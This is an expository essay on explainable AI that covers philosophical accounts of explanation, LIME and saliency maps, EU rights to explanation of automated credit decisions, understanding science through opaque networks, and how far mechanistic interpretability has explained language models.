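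They list five things that can make a decision hard to explain: secrecy, an audience without technical knowledge, a model too complex to reason about, inputs that match no familiar concept, and missing background knowledge. They illustrate the difference between the last two with an imagined program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from street cameras. If it relies on scattered pixels from many cameras, we can't connect these with anything we know about traffic. If it relies on a car park at the other end of the city, we recognise the car park but don't know why it should matter. Sometimes changing the model is better than explaining more. The lender, for example, could make its decisions easier to explain by dropping the special rule for people under 30.

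Nyrup and Robinson accept an odd consequence of the definition. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma, and the only purpose of an explanation is to help his relatives tell a coherent story about his illness. If they believe in astrology, the positions of the stars may count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson answer that we nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives only coherence would be paternalistic. They would rather argue openly about which purposes matter than settle the question by defining "explanation". The earlier remedy for van Fraassen's theory would also exclude the stars, because it uses the purpose only to select among real causes. That seems safer with a lender, which might otherwise call any story that leaves people content a good explanation.

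In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) define explanation without reference to purposes. We can deduce a neural network's output from its input and its internal settings, much as Hempel and Oppenheim deduced the movement of the mercury in a thermometer. They argue that this deduction explains the output however long it is, because complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being one. On this view, people who ask for explainable AI usually want a way to turn an explanation they can't understand into one they can.

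Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concludes that explanations in the traditional sense are mostly impossible for opaque models, because they would have to be true and nobody has access to the true reasons for such a model's particular decisions. He proposes aiming instead at understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood, and gives two further reasons for doing so. Science students are supposed to work towards the explanations that experts have, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist. And whether people trust a model depends on their interests and their attitude to risk, as well as on what they know about it.

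Once trained, a typical network that classifies applications does the same calculation every time, so the deduction that Erasmus and colleagues describe exists. Páez argues that it is impossible, partly because engineers build randomness into such networks, but the randomness he describes is in selecting the data, training and evaluation. He is right that the deduction would be no use to the applicant. The two positions therefore differ less about what she needs than about what to call it.

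A more practical disagreement is about where the purposes come from. Zhou and Danks start from the goals a person has, and argue that someone who can reach all her goals with an unintelligible system has little reason to demand a different one. Nyrup and Robinson start from the purposes under discussion, which may be a regulator's. Suppose the applicant only wants the loan. The lender's advice is then enough on Zhou and Danks's approach, but on Nyrup and Robinson's, a regulator can say that the decision is not yet explainable to her because she ought to be able to contest it. Nyrup and Robinson's approach works better here, because she can't want to contest a practice she has never heard of.

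Zhou and Danks also accept that a falsehood can make a system more intelligible to someone if it helps her reach her goals. The lender might tell the applicant that debt must not exceed a quarter of income. The actual rule is different, but at her income of 40, both require her to get her debt down to 10. If her income fell to 30, the simpler rule would allow her a debt of 7.5, when her true limit would be 5. A lender that gives her the simpler rule should therefore add that she can rely on it only if her income doesn't fall.

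### Partial and total, local and global

Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean replacing one explanation with a more understandable one. They call an interpretation total if it changes the explanandum, the explanans and the reasoning that connects them, and partial if at least one of these three parts stays the same.

Suppose the lender's computer records "v3 = 1, s = 16, s < 20, output 0". A clerk rewrites this as "You are under 30, so we counted your debt twice. That left 16, which is less than 20, so we refused the loan." This is a total interpretation because even the explanandum, the thing being explained, has changed from an output of 0 to the refusal of a loan. The interpretation would be partial if the first explanation had already been about the refusal and the clerk had only replaced a long calculation with a shorter one. The distinction depends on whether the explanandum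 changes, not on how much the clerk leaves out, so a partial interpretation can still be complete.

One explanation is local relative to another if it explains only some of what the other explains. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to remove minus signs, so that both 3 and −3 become 3. If we explain only what it does with positive numbers, we can say that the output equals the input. This explanation is simple and completely accurate for those numbers, but it doesn't cover what happens to −3.

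The lender's rule behaves in the same way. For everyone under 30 it is just

income − 2 × debt ≥ 20,

which doesn't mention age. The applicant could learn this formula, use it to predict the lender's decision about every friend younger than 30, and never make a mistake. She would understand very well how the lender treats people like her, but she still wouldn't know that it treats other people differently. To contest the refusal, she needs at least one comparison with somebody older. The auditor needs the global explanation, which covers applicants of every age.

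### A straight line around one decision

When a model is opaque, nobody can simply read off a local rule like this one. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published a method for approximating it, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. It produces a post hoc explanation, one that someone constructs after the decision without changing the original model. For a loan application, the steps are roughly these:

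1. Make many altered copies of the application, with a slightly different income, debt or age.
2. Run the original model on each copy and record the result.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the real application.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results.
5. Report how much each input counts in the linear model.

In symbols, LIME looks for a linear model g that makes

Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

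as small as possible without using too many inputs. Here z runs over the altered copies, f is the original model, and w(z) is the weight of each copy. An approximation that usually gives the same results as the original near the real application has high local faithfulness.

LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and his colleagues used it on a network that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, and found that the network relied on the snow. Most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow, and most of the huskies weren't.

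Now apply the method to the lender's score for the 27-year-old. If all the altered copies are between 25 and 29 years old, the best linear model is

score = income − 2 × debt + 0 × age.

It is perfectly faithful for these ages, and it gives age no importance at all.

Suppose we use a wider range instead, from 24 to 35. To keep the arithmetic short, we can hold income at 40 and debt at 12, and give each age the same weight. The true score is 16 up to the age of 29 and 28 from then on. The straight line that fits these scores best is about

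score = 22 + 1.51 × (age − 29.5).

| Age | Lender's score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 16 | 18.2 |
| 29 | 16 | 21.2 |
| 30 | 28 | 22.8 |
| 35 | 28 | 30.3 |

The line shows that age matters, but it wrongly suggests that every birthday adds about one and a half points, when only the thirtieth makes a difference. It would also lead the applicant to expect a loan at 29, when the lender would still refuse her.

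So the narrow range gives an accurate line that hides the role of age, which shows up in the inaccurate line from the wide range. The narrow range is the better choice for someone who wants to know how much debt to pay off. To look for unequal treatment, someone should use the wide range and then query the model directly about ages near 30. The applicant can't do any of this herself, because she can't run the lender's model.

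### Rationalization or idealization

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks we should use models simple enough to understand directly for important decisions, and says they are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They argue that the reasons these explanations give may not be the model's actual reasons, and that people are left with a false impression that they understand the model.

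The philosopher Will Fleisher defends methods such as LIME against this objection, which he reconstructs as follows:

1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It sometimes gives a different result from the original.
3. If both of these are true of an explanation, it probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations don't provide much understanding.

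Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a simple model always gave the same results as an opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. He rejects the third because the ideal gas law also misdescribes gases and sometimes makes wrong predictions, yet learning it helps people understand them better. In his view, LIME's linear models are idealizations of the same kind. They are simple enough to use, they show what makes no difference by setting it to zero, and they leave out some real causes so that the relevant ones stand out. He grants that anyone can make up a simple, false model, so these features count in a model's favour only if it also fits the evidence and predicts well.

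This answers the general objection well, since explanations need not copy the model they explain, but it helps the applicant less. When a physicist says that molecules have no size, a competent reader knows this is false and understands that size doesn't matter here. But a zero next to "age" in a loan report isn't obviously false, and the applicant will probably think the lender ignores her age.

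Fleisher knows that what LIME treats as unimportant may be unimportant only near the original application. He defends the focus on small changes by saying that people are more likely to be able to make them. That is right if the applicant wants the loan. But if she wants to contest the refusal, the changes that matter are often ones she can't make, such as changing her age to 35.

Physicists also know roughly at which pressures the ideal gas law fails. Finding out where a straight line stops being accurate for an opaque model may take many more queries, and usually only the lender can make them. LIME and SHAP, the method that divided each borrower's predicted risk among the facts about him, sometimes rank different inputs as most important for the same decision. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can fool both. LIME's altered copies often combine values that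 no real applicant would have. A lender could write a program that recognizes such copies and counts debt only once for them, whatever the age, while still doubling it for real people under 30. Even an auditor who used LIME with a wide range of ages would then find nothing wrong.

Fleisher admits that good post hoc explanations may be rare now, and argues only that nothing rules them out in principle. He suggests judging them as we judge scientific models, by how well they fit and predict. That is sensible for an auditor who can test them on thousands of cases. An applicant who has seen only one decision can't test them this way, so someone else has to do the testing for her.

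### Reasons in everyday terms

Perhaps she doesn't need an explanation of the model's workings, or even an approximation of them. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that the kind of reasons people give each other are often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. When a council bans tall buildings, we want to hear that the councillors wanted to protect the parks and believed the ban would do so. We don't ask how their brains produced the decision. If a machine takes over an official's job, Zerilli thinks we should start by holding it to the same standard, because although its inner workings may be obscure, those of a human brain are too.

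Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended treating a chess computer as an agent that wants to win and knows the rules, because this lets us predict its moves without studying its circuits. He says only that describing machines this way can be useful, not that they literally have beliefs, and he sets two requirements. The explanation must be brief enough to follow, and it must let us predict the system's decisions in other cases at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. He thinks neither requirement demands much detail, and cites a tool for assessing offenders that had 137 variables. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using just the offender's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool. But this doesn't show that the formula predicts the tool's own results, since two methods can be equally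 accurate overall and still disagree about many individual offenders.

An explanation of this kind for the lender's model might be "It treats debt as riskier when the borrower is under 30". This is short, lets the applicant predict that a 35-year-old with the same finances would do better, and gives her grounds to challenge the refusal. Zerilli is right about this case, because the applicant doesn't need code or a list of calculations.

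But the wrong explanation can meet his requirement of predictive accuracy. Suppose the lender says only, "We want at least 20 left when we subtract debt from income." Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 are under 30, and 30 of these would have received a loan if the lender had counted their debt once. The shorter explanation correctly predicts 970 of the 1,000 decisions, but the 30 it gets wrong are those of the people who have reason to complain. A test of an explanation should therefore report its accuracy for each group as well as overall.

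The comparison with officials also has limits. People's stated reasons are sometimes rationalizations, as Zerilli acknowledges, so matching them may be a low standard. Someone who doubts an official's reasons can ask her more questions, whereas a printed explanation from a model may be all the applicant gets. And the company that chooses the explanation might have hidden motives, even though Zerilli is right that the credit model itself has none.

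He names several exceptions himself. An everyday explanation is not enough if it predicts badly, or if an engineer needs to repair the system. Simple systems should give deeper explanations, so by this standard our lender should state its whole rule. An everyday explanation may also fall short because we lack background knowledge. One medical program found that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered more often than others, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Concluding that they needed less care would have been dangerous. The lender's records might show that indebted people under 30 default more often, but if the lender had been charging them higher interest, the records would not prove that their age made them riskier. The applicant would know the lender's reason for refusing her but still couldn't tell whether it was a good one.

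### Who decides what the explanation is for

A lender usually prefers explanations that help applicants succeed next time, while an applicant may want one that helps her show that the lender treated her unfairly. Speith and colleagues cite work by Sebastian Bordt and others on such "adversarial" settings, where the people giving an explanation and the people receiving it have different interests. The lender can pick, from many true explanations, the one least likely to cause a complaint.

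Nyrup and Robinson deliberately leave the question of whose purposes should count to ethics. The lender has some fair reasons to withhold its rule. It paid for the model, competitors could copy a published rule, and applicants could exploit one, for instance by moving a debt into a relative's name for a week. But the applicant bears the consequences, and she can't judge whether the lender has left out something important if she doesn't know what it left out. Speith and colleagues discuss Kate Vredenburgh's view that people subject to such decisions need information about the system so that they can find their way through its rules to reach their own goals, and can hold the people who decide to account. Telling the applicant "Cut your debt to 10" helps her reach her goal but doesn't help her hold the lender to account.

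An applicant who knows the whole rule can work out that a debt of 10 would be enough, but she can't work out the rule from that fact alone. An explanation that lets her contest the decision may therefore also serve the lender's declared purpose, at least if the rule is short. If the rule is long, she may need two explanations, and the lender can show an auditor the details it wants to keep secret.

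European Union law settles part of this dispute. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case, C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that this entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result.

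The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. She must be able to see which of her data the system used and how. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. It linked her right to an explanation with her ability to challenge the decision, so the company can't choose for itself what purpose the explanation serves. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

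By this standard, "Cut your debt to 10" probably falls short, because it doesn't reveal that the lender used her age. The lender could instead send her "income − debt × (1 + [age < 30]) ≥ 20", where the square brackets equal 1 if she is under 30 and 0 otherwise. This contains the whole rule, but few applicants could read it. "We subtract your debt from your income, counting the debt twice if you are under 30, and at least 20 must be left" contains the same information and would be much more likely to satisfy the Court.

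Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask an organization that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, whereas the rules behind the Austrian case concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

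Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the first of them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is uncertain whether the delay affects it. For now, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a more certain claim under the GDPR than under Article 86.

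## Learning about the world from a poorly understood model

The loan applicant had to understand the lender's model because it determined whether she got the money. A researcher who uses a model to predict schizophrenia is usually more interested in the disease than in the model, so the question is how well she has to understand the model before she can use it to understand the disease.

Scientists who write a model's equations themselves normally know what is in it. But many scientists now use deep neural networks, which turn an input into numbers and pass these through many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. The modeller chooses the layers and the function. A program then sets the weights, sometimes hundreds of millions of them, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors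 on known examples. Afterwards, nobody can usually say what most of the weights contribute.

### Factorials and segregated neighbourhoods

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this matters less than people think. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing how a computer carries out the model's steps.
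2. They do need evidence that the dependencies in the model also hold in the world.
3. A deep network hides more than an ordinary program, but not everything, because its makers know how they built, trained and tested it.
4. Equally opaque networks provide different amounts of understanding, depending on how much evidence links them to the world.
5. So it is mainly weak evidence, and not opacity, that limits what we can understand with deep networks.

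Her simplest example for the first premise is a subroutine that computes factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. One program may write out the whole chain before multiplying, while another keeps a running product. A climate scientist can use a climate model that needs factorials without knowing which program it contains. The difference matters only for other questions, such as how to check the state of the calculation halfway through.

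The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a richer example. Two kinds of coins on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore moves only if fewer than three are of its own kind. This rule represents a mild preference, since a coin can stay where its own kind is in the minority, yet the board is segregated by the time the coins stop moving. Other people have since programmed the model in many ways, and we can learn something about segregation from the result without knowing which programming language they used or which coin moved when.

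Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, which describes how something could come about. It shows that individual preferences could segregate a town even without racist institutions. A how-actually explanation would describe what segregated a real town. When Schelling introduced the model, he had no evidence that such preferences had segregated any real town. Sullivan calls this link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. Years later, W. A. V. Clark tested the model against real populations and found limited support. The model had not changed, but with this evidence it could help to explain actual segregation.

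Sullivan accepts that a model can be too opaque. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we could hardly explain anything with it.

### Three equally opaque networks

To show that evidence makes the difference, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. They then tested how well it could predict which of 78 medical problems doctors would diagnose in 76,214 patients in 2014, given those patients' records up to 2013. It raised predictive accuracy by 15% and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict.

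Surprisingly, Deep Patient had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so little can be inferred about a patient from the fact that she has had the test. Sullivan infers from this that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. She concludes that Deep Patient can point to correlations worth studying, but that link uncertainty still prevents it from explaining why people fall ill.

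Another network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous, and its makers claim it does this better than dermatologists. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma. Sullivan therefore thinks this network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of the training photographs showed.

The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. Given five pictures each of two men, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and posing, which have nothing to do with hormones, and Sullivan argues that it gives us no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation.

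The comparison shows that evidence matters, but it doesn't rule out that opacity matters too. If two plants grow in equally poor soil and we water only one, the difference between them shows that plants need water, but not that the soil is good enough. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make the same logical point in a reply to Sullivan.

The melanoma case has a further gap, because knowing that a mole's colour and outline can be signs of cancer doesn't show that the network uses them. Suppose doctors had put a ruler next to the moles that worried them most before photographing them. The network might then have learned to detect rulers. We would learn nothing about cancer from its results, even though the medical evidence about moles would be just as strong.

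### Why a network is not like a factorial

Räz and Beisbart first criticize the comparison with factorials. A climate scientist can ignore how the subroutine works because she knows which function it computes. A short rule gives her the right output for every input.

They contrast this with a standard machine learning exercise, in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. People have labelled 70,000 of them for training and testing. At a billion images a second, a computer running since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷.

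We therefore know the ideal function, which gives each image the digit that a person would see in it, only for a tiny sample. Most of the 10²³⁶ images are meaningless specks whose classification hardly matters, but even those that look like digits are far too many to label. The network's function sometimes differs from the ideal one. We can find its value for any image by running the network, but we have no short description of it, and even researchers sometimes can't predict how a slight change to an image will affect the output.

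The comparison with Schelling's model has a similar weakness. Schelling chose the rule himself, and it fits into one sentence, so anyone can think about what would happen if people wanted half their neighbours to be like them. As Sullivan notes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, machine-learning models start from data rather than from a theory or hypothesis. Their makers know how they trained them, which may be a good reason to expect correct answers, but it doesn't show how the models reach those answers.

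### What saliency maps can show

Sullivan also relies on saliency maps, which mark the pixels of an image that most affect the network's output. Like LIME, they can show that a network recognises wolves by the snow. She thinks we can learn enough from such checks about how a network works at a high level.

In its basic form, a saliency map shows how steeply the output f changes with each pixel. If sᵢ is the slope for pixel i, then a small change δᵢ in each pixel changes the output by about

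Σ sᵢ · δᵢ.

This holds only close to the original image. Even a similar-looking photograph may have a completely different map, so it would take a huge number of maps to find out how the network behaves in general.

A map can also miss what matters in a single image. Suppose a network's score for "wolf" is the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a measures how pointed the ears are and b measures how much snow there is. In a photograph with a = 1 and b = 1, the score is 1, and it stays at 1 if either number falls slightly. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the map marks neither the ears nor the snow, even though the score would be 0 if a and b were both 0.

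In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should look very different after either change. Some widely used methods failed because their maps changed little. Räz and Beisbart conclude that a map can reveal a fault in a network, but that a sensible-looking map does not prove that the network is sound.

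### A weak claim and a strong one

Räz and Beisbart argue that Sullivan's claim is true but not very interesting if "understanding" means something weak, and false if it means understanding-why. They grant that a poorly understood network can predict well and lead researchers to new ideas. It can also add to someone's objectual understanding by revealing correlations, much as classifying animals helped biologists who could not explain them. But in their view, none of this explains why anything happens. Even Deep Patient's how-possibly explanation only covers how one model could predict many diseases, not how anyone could develop them.

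Räz and Beisbart argue that understanding-why requires us to know why a network's predictions are correct, and that often we don't. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels. The networks learned the labels anyway, which they could do only by memorising them. It is therefore puzzling that similar networks trained on real data do well on new images rather than simply memorising the training data. Researchers had only partly explained this when Räz and Beisbart wrote their reply. If we don't know why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, like the medical program that found asthma patients to be at low risk from pneumonia.

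Sullivan could say that this is just link uncertainty again. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, means understanding the network itself, so the two problems can't be separated cleanly. This is their best argument, because Sullivan wants evidence that the dependencies a model uncovers also exist in the world. In Schelling's model everyone can see what the dependency is, so researchers could look for it in real cities. With Deep Patient, they would first have to find out what its predictions depend on. But Sullivan still seems right that they could stop there, without learning how millions of weights produce this dependence.

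### Whether the network contains an explanation

In 2025 Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, set out what it would take for a network to provide understanding-why. He considers a scientist who has trained a network and used it to predict something, but knows little else about it. She understands why the predicted event happens only if

- the network contains an explanation of the event, which must include something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and nothing irrelevant;
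- the explanation is correct, at least in its central respects;
- she accepts the explanation;
- she has good reasons to accept it;
- she can use it, for instance to work out what would have happened if things had been slightly different.

Beisbart leaves open what exactly makes an argument an explanation, so that his conclusion doesn't depend on any one theory. His main example is a set of networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers had put almost no meteorology into them. We can write what such a network does as an argument:

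1. The weather is now x.
2. Later weather depends on the present weather as the function f says.
3. So the later weather will be f(x).

The second step doesn't state a law or a cause. Someone might be able to break f down into parts that do, but a scientist who has only trained and run the network can't tell whether this is possible, so she has no explanation to accept or use. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it.

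She could still answer what-if questions by changing the network's input and running it again. Beisbart replies that the scientist and the computer then have this ability together, whereas the question was whether she herself understands. This seems too strict, because the climate scientist who understands climate change through her model also needs a computer to answer most questions. A better reply is that the climate scientist, unlike the network's user, knows which laws her program applies.

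Sometimes researchers do find a law in a network. Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of the planets, but they had designed the network to represent forces between bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

He also denies that removing link uncertainty would be enough, because we might have excellent evidence that a network accurately tracks correlations in the world and still have no explanation of them. Correct predictions about an extremely wide range of things might be a reason to think a network had found the underlying laws, but Beisbart thinks the networks he discusses are too narrow for this. Freeborn (2026) gives a further reason for caution in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, arguing that training usually produces a patchwork of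 parts that each work locally, with little pressure to unify them once the predictions are good enough.

### Complex models and practical skills

Some philosophers worry that science has to choose between prediction and understanding. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that models of the brain are either easy to understand or accurate, but not both. Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that this confuses how easily we can understand a model with how much it can help us understand the brain.

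They imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model just adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five with different weights, but she leaves out the fifth and sometimes mixes up the weights. Suppose the correct formula is

0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

and each factor is 10. The correct answer is 27. Bob predicts 20, and Alice, if she forgets only the fifth factor, predicts 26. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the system better although she understands her model less well.

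This shows that half understanding a good model can be better than fully understanding a poor one. But Alice knows most of the factors in her model and roughly how much each counts, and users of an opaque network usually don't. Crook and Kästner accept that someone has to interpret the network, and they expect scientists to combine what they learn from it with other evidence.

One of their cases shows how much researchers can learn without looking at individual weights. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to keep items in memory for a short time. In some of these networks, connections could briefly change in strength after use, as they do in the brain. Both kinds of network coped with distractions, but the performance of those with changeable connections declined more gradually when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex in primates.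 The researchers could learn from the comparison because they had designed the difference between the networks.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart argues that someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it reliably for her own goals and deserves credit for having learned them. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acids, can therefore have some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. Stuart denies that the program itself has any, because it isn't responsible for what it can do.

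This account doesn't require a network to represent anything. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) reports that some people doubt networks do, because single units often respond to strange mixtures of features and some weights may have no meaning. Stuart suggests that we could then judge a network as we judge a hammer, by how well it serves its purpose.

He also argues that explaining things often takes practical skills, since grasping an explanation is a skill. That is plausible, but the skills are not enough. A biologist may be skilled at getting reliable results from AlphaFold without knowing why any protein folds as it does. It is also unclear why credit should matter. If two biologists can do the same things with the program, it would be odd to say that one understands less because she learned without effort. Stuart allows that such a person may have a deviant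 kind of pragmatic understanding.

### What such a model is good enough for

Researchers can use a network for prediction while knowing very little about how it works, as long as they have tested it on cases like those they will use it for. Testing the melanoma network on darker skin would show that it is unreliable there, without anyone looking at its weights. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which, like Kepler's laws, describe how quantities vary together without giving the mechanism.

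Researchers have to know what the network relies on before they can use it to suggest a possible cause. Deep Patient's accuracy alone doesn't suggest any cause of schizophrenia, but if researchers found that its predictions depended heavily on, say, an earlier infection, they would have a how-possibly explanation to investigate.

Researchers who only want ideas to test don't need a very reliable method for explaining a network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that imperfect explanations can still advance science if researchers test the resulting hypotheses. Suppose 10 out of 200 genes affect a disease, and a laboratory can afford to test 20. If it picks them at random, it will find one on average. If it tests a list of 20 from a network and a quarter of the list is right, it will find five. The list does have to be better than chance, however. Oh cites a proof by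 Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods, including SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing about how a network behaves.

Showing an actual cause takes more, but it doesn't always require looking inside the model. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger studied a random forest, the same kind of model that scored the loans for Chromik and colleagues, trained on monthly temperatures and influences that warm or cool the atmosphere. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human influence. If the model is accurate, this suggests that people caused at least part of the warming.

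Beisbart accepts this reasoning but points out that it can go wrong if an input merely accompanies a cause that the model leaves out. By the same reasoning, if a network predicted storms from barometer readings alone, we could conclude that barometers cause storms. We know enough about barometers to reject this. The climate researchers also needed to know a good deal about what warms the atmosphere before they could trust what their model seemed to show.

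## How much of a neural network has been explained

Researchers can also study a network's internal computation to find out what its predictions depend on. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network by what its parts represent and how they combine to produce an output. LIME and saliency maps relate outputs to inputs but provide little information about the steps in between.

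Most of this work is on large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Individual units are a poor basis for an explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual account is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many units. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activations that often correspond to one concept, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

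These explanations are still partial, even for small models, so researchers need a way to say how far one goes.

### The replacement test

A common test is to put the explanation in place of the part of the network it explains, and measure how much of the network's performance survives. Suppose a network's average prediction error is 2.0. If we delete one part, the error rises to 10.0, and if we substitute our explanation of that part, it is 2.4. The explanation has recovered

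(10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 95%

of the performance that the deletion destroyed. This sounds nearly complete, but the score depends on what we compare the explanation with. Suppose we had fixed the part's output at its average value instead of deleting it, and the error had risen only to 4.0. The same explanation would then have recovered (4.0 − 2.4) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 80%. And an error of 2.4 may be what we would get from a much weaker network.

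Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found such a difference in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set, and rebuilds the activations from those features. Theirs had 16 million features and described GPT-4's activations at a single point, five-sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, they recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the activations to zero. But with the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

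Both figures describe the same autoencoder. The first overstates its quality, because setting all the activations to zero at that point ruins the model, so even a poor substitute does much better by comparison. Language models improve slowly as developers spend more on training them, so a small increase in error can undo a great deal of training. The second figure therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder explained a tenth of GPT-4. It is still the more useful figure, because it indicates how good a model we would have if we kept only what the features capture.

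Neither figure shows that anyone understands the features. With enough features, an autoencoder could have a separate one for every possible list of activations. It would rebuild each list perfectly and explain nothing, like the person who has memorised an answer to every question. People can also misdescribe a feature. One feature responded to "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". The description "responds to 'stop'" scored well on an earlier test, although it wrongly predicts a response wherever else the word appears.

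Gao and colleagues suggested a stricter test that covers both problems. It uses the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature will respond, rebuilds the activations from these predictions, and then measures the model's performance with them. They tried this on GPT-2, a much smaller model, using simple descriptions based on short strings of words. The descriptions captured more of the model than pairs of neighbouring words would, but that is a weak baseline.

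### Dallas, Texas and Austin

An autoencoder describes activations at one point, but not how the network gets from one point to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to replace some of these steps. Its features do the calculations that a language model's layers would otherwise perform on each word. They kept the original attention layers, which move information between words.

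In a 2025 test on an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher for ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives about 50% for a complete replacement, though it may be repeating the 2025 result.

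To study a single prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. The corrections make the replacement match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret them, so the match does not show that the features explain everything. With this replacement, researchers can draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

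Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin also contributed, but it could not fully explain the model's answer.

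Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure doesn't measure what share of the model they had explained. Other researchers can still infer from it that the method will often fail.

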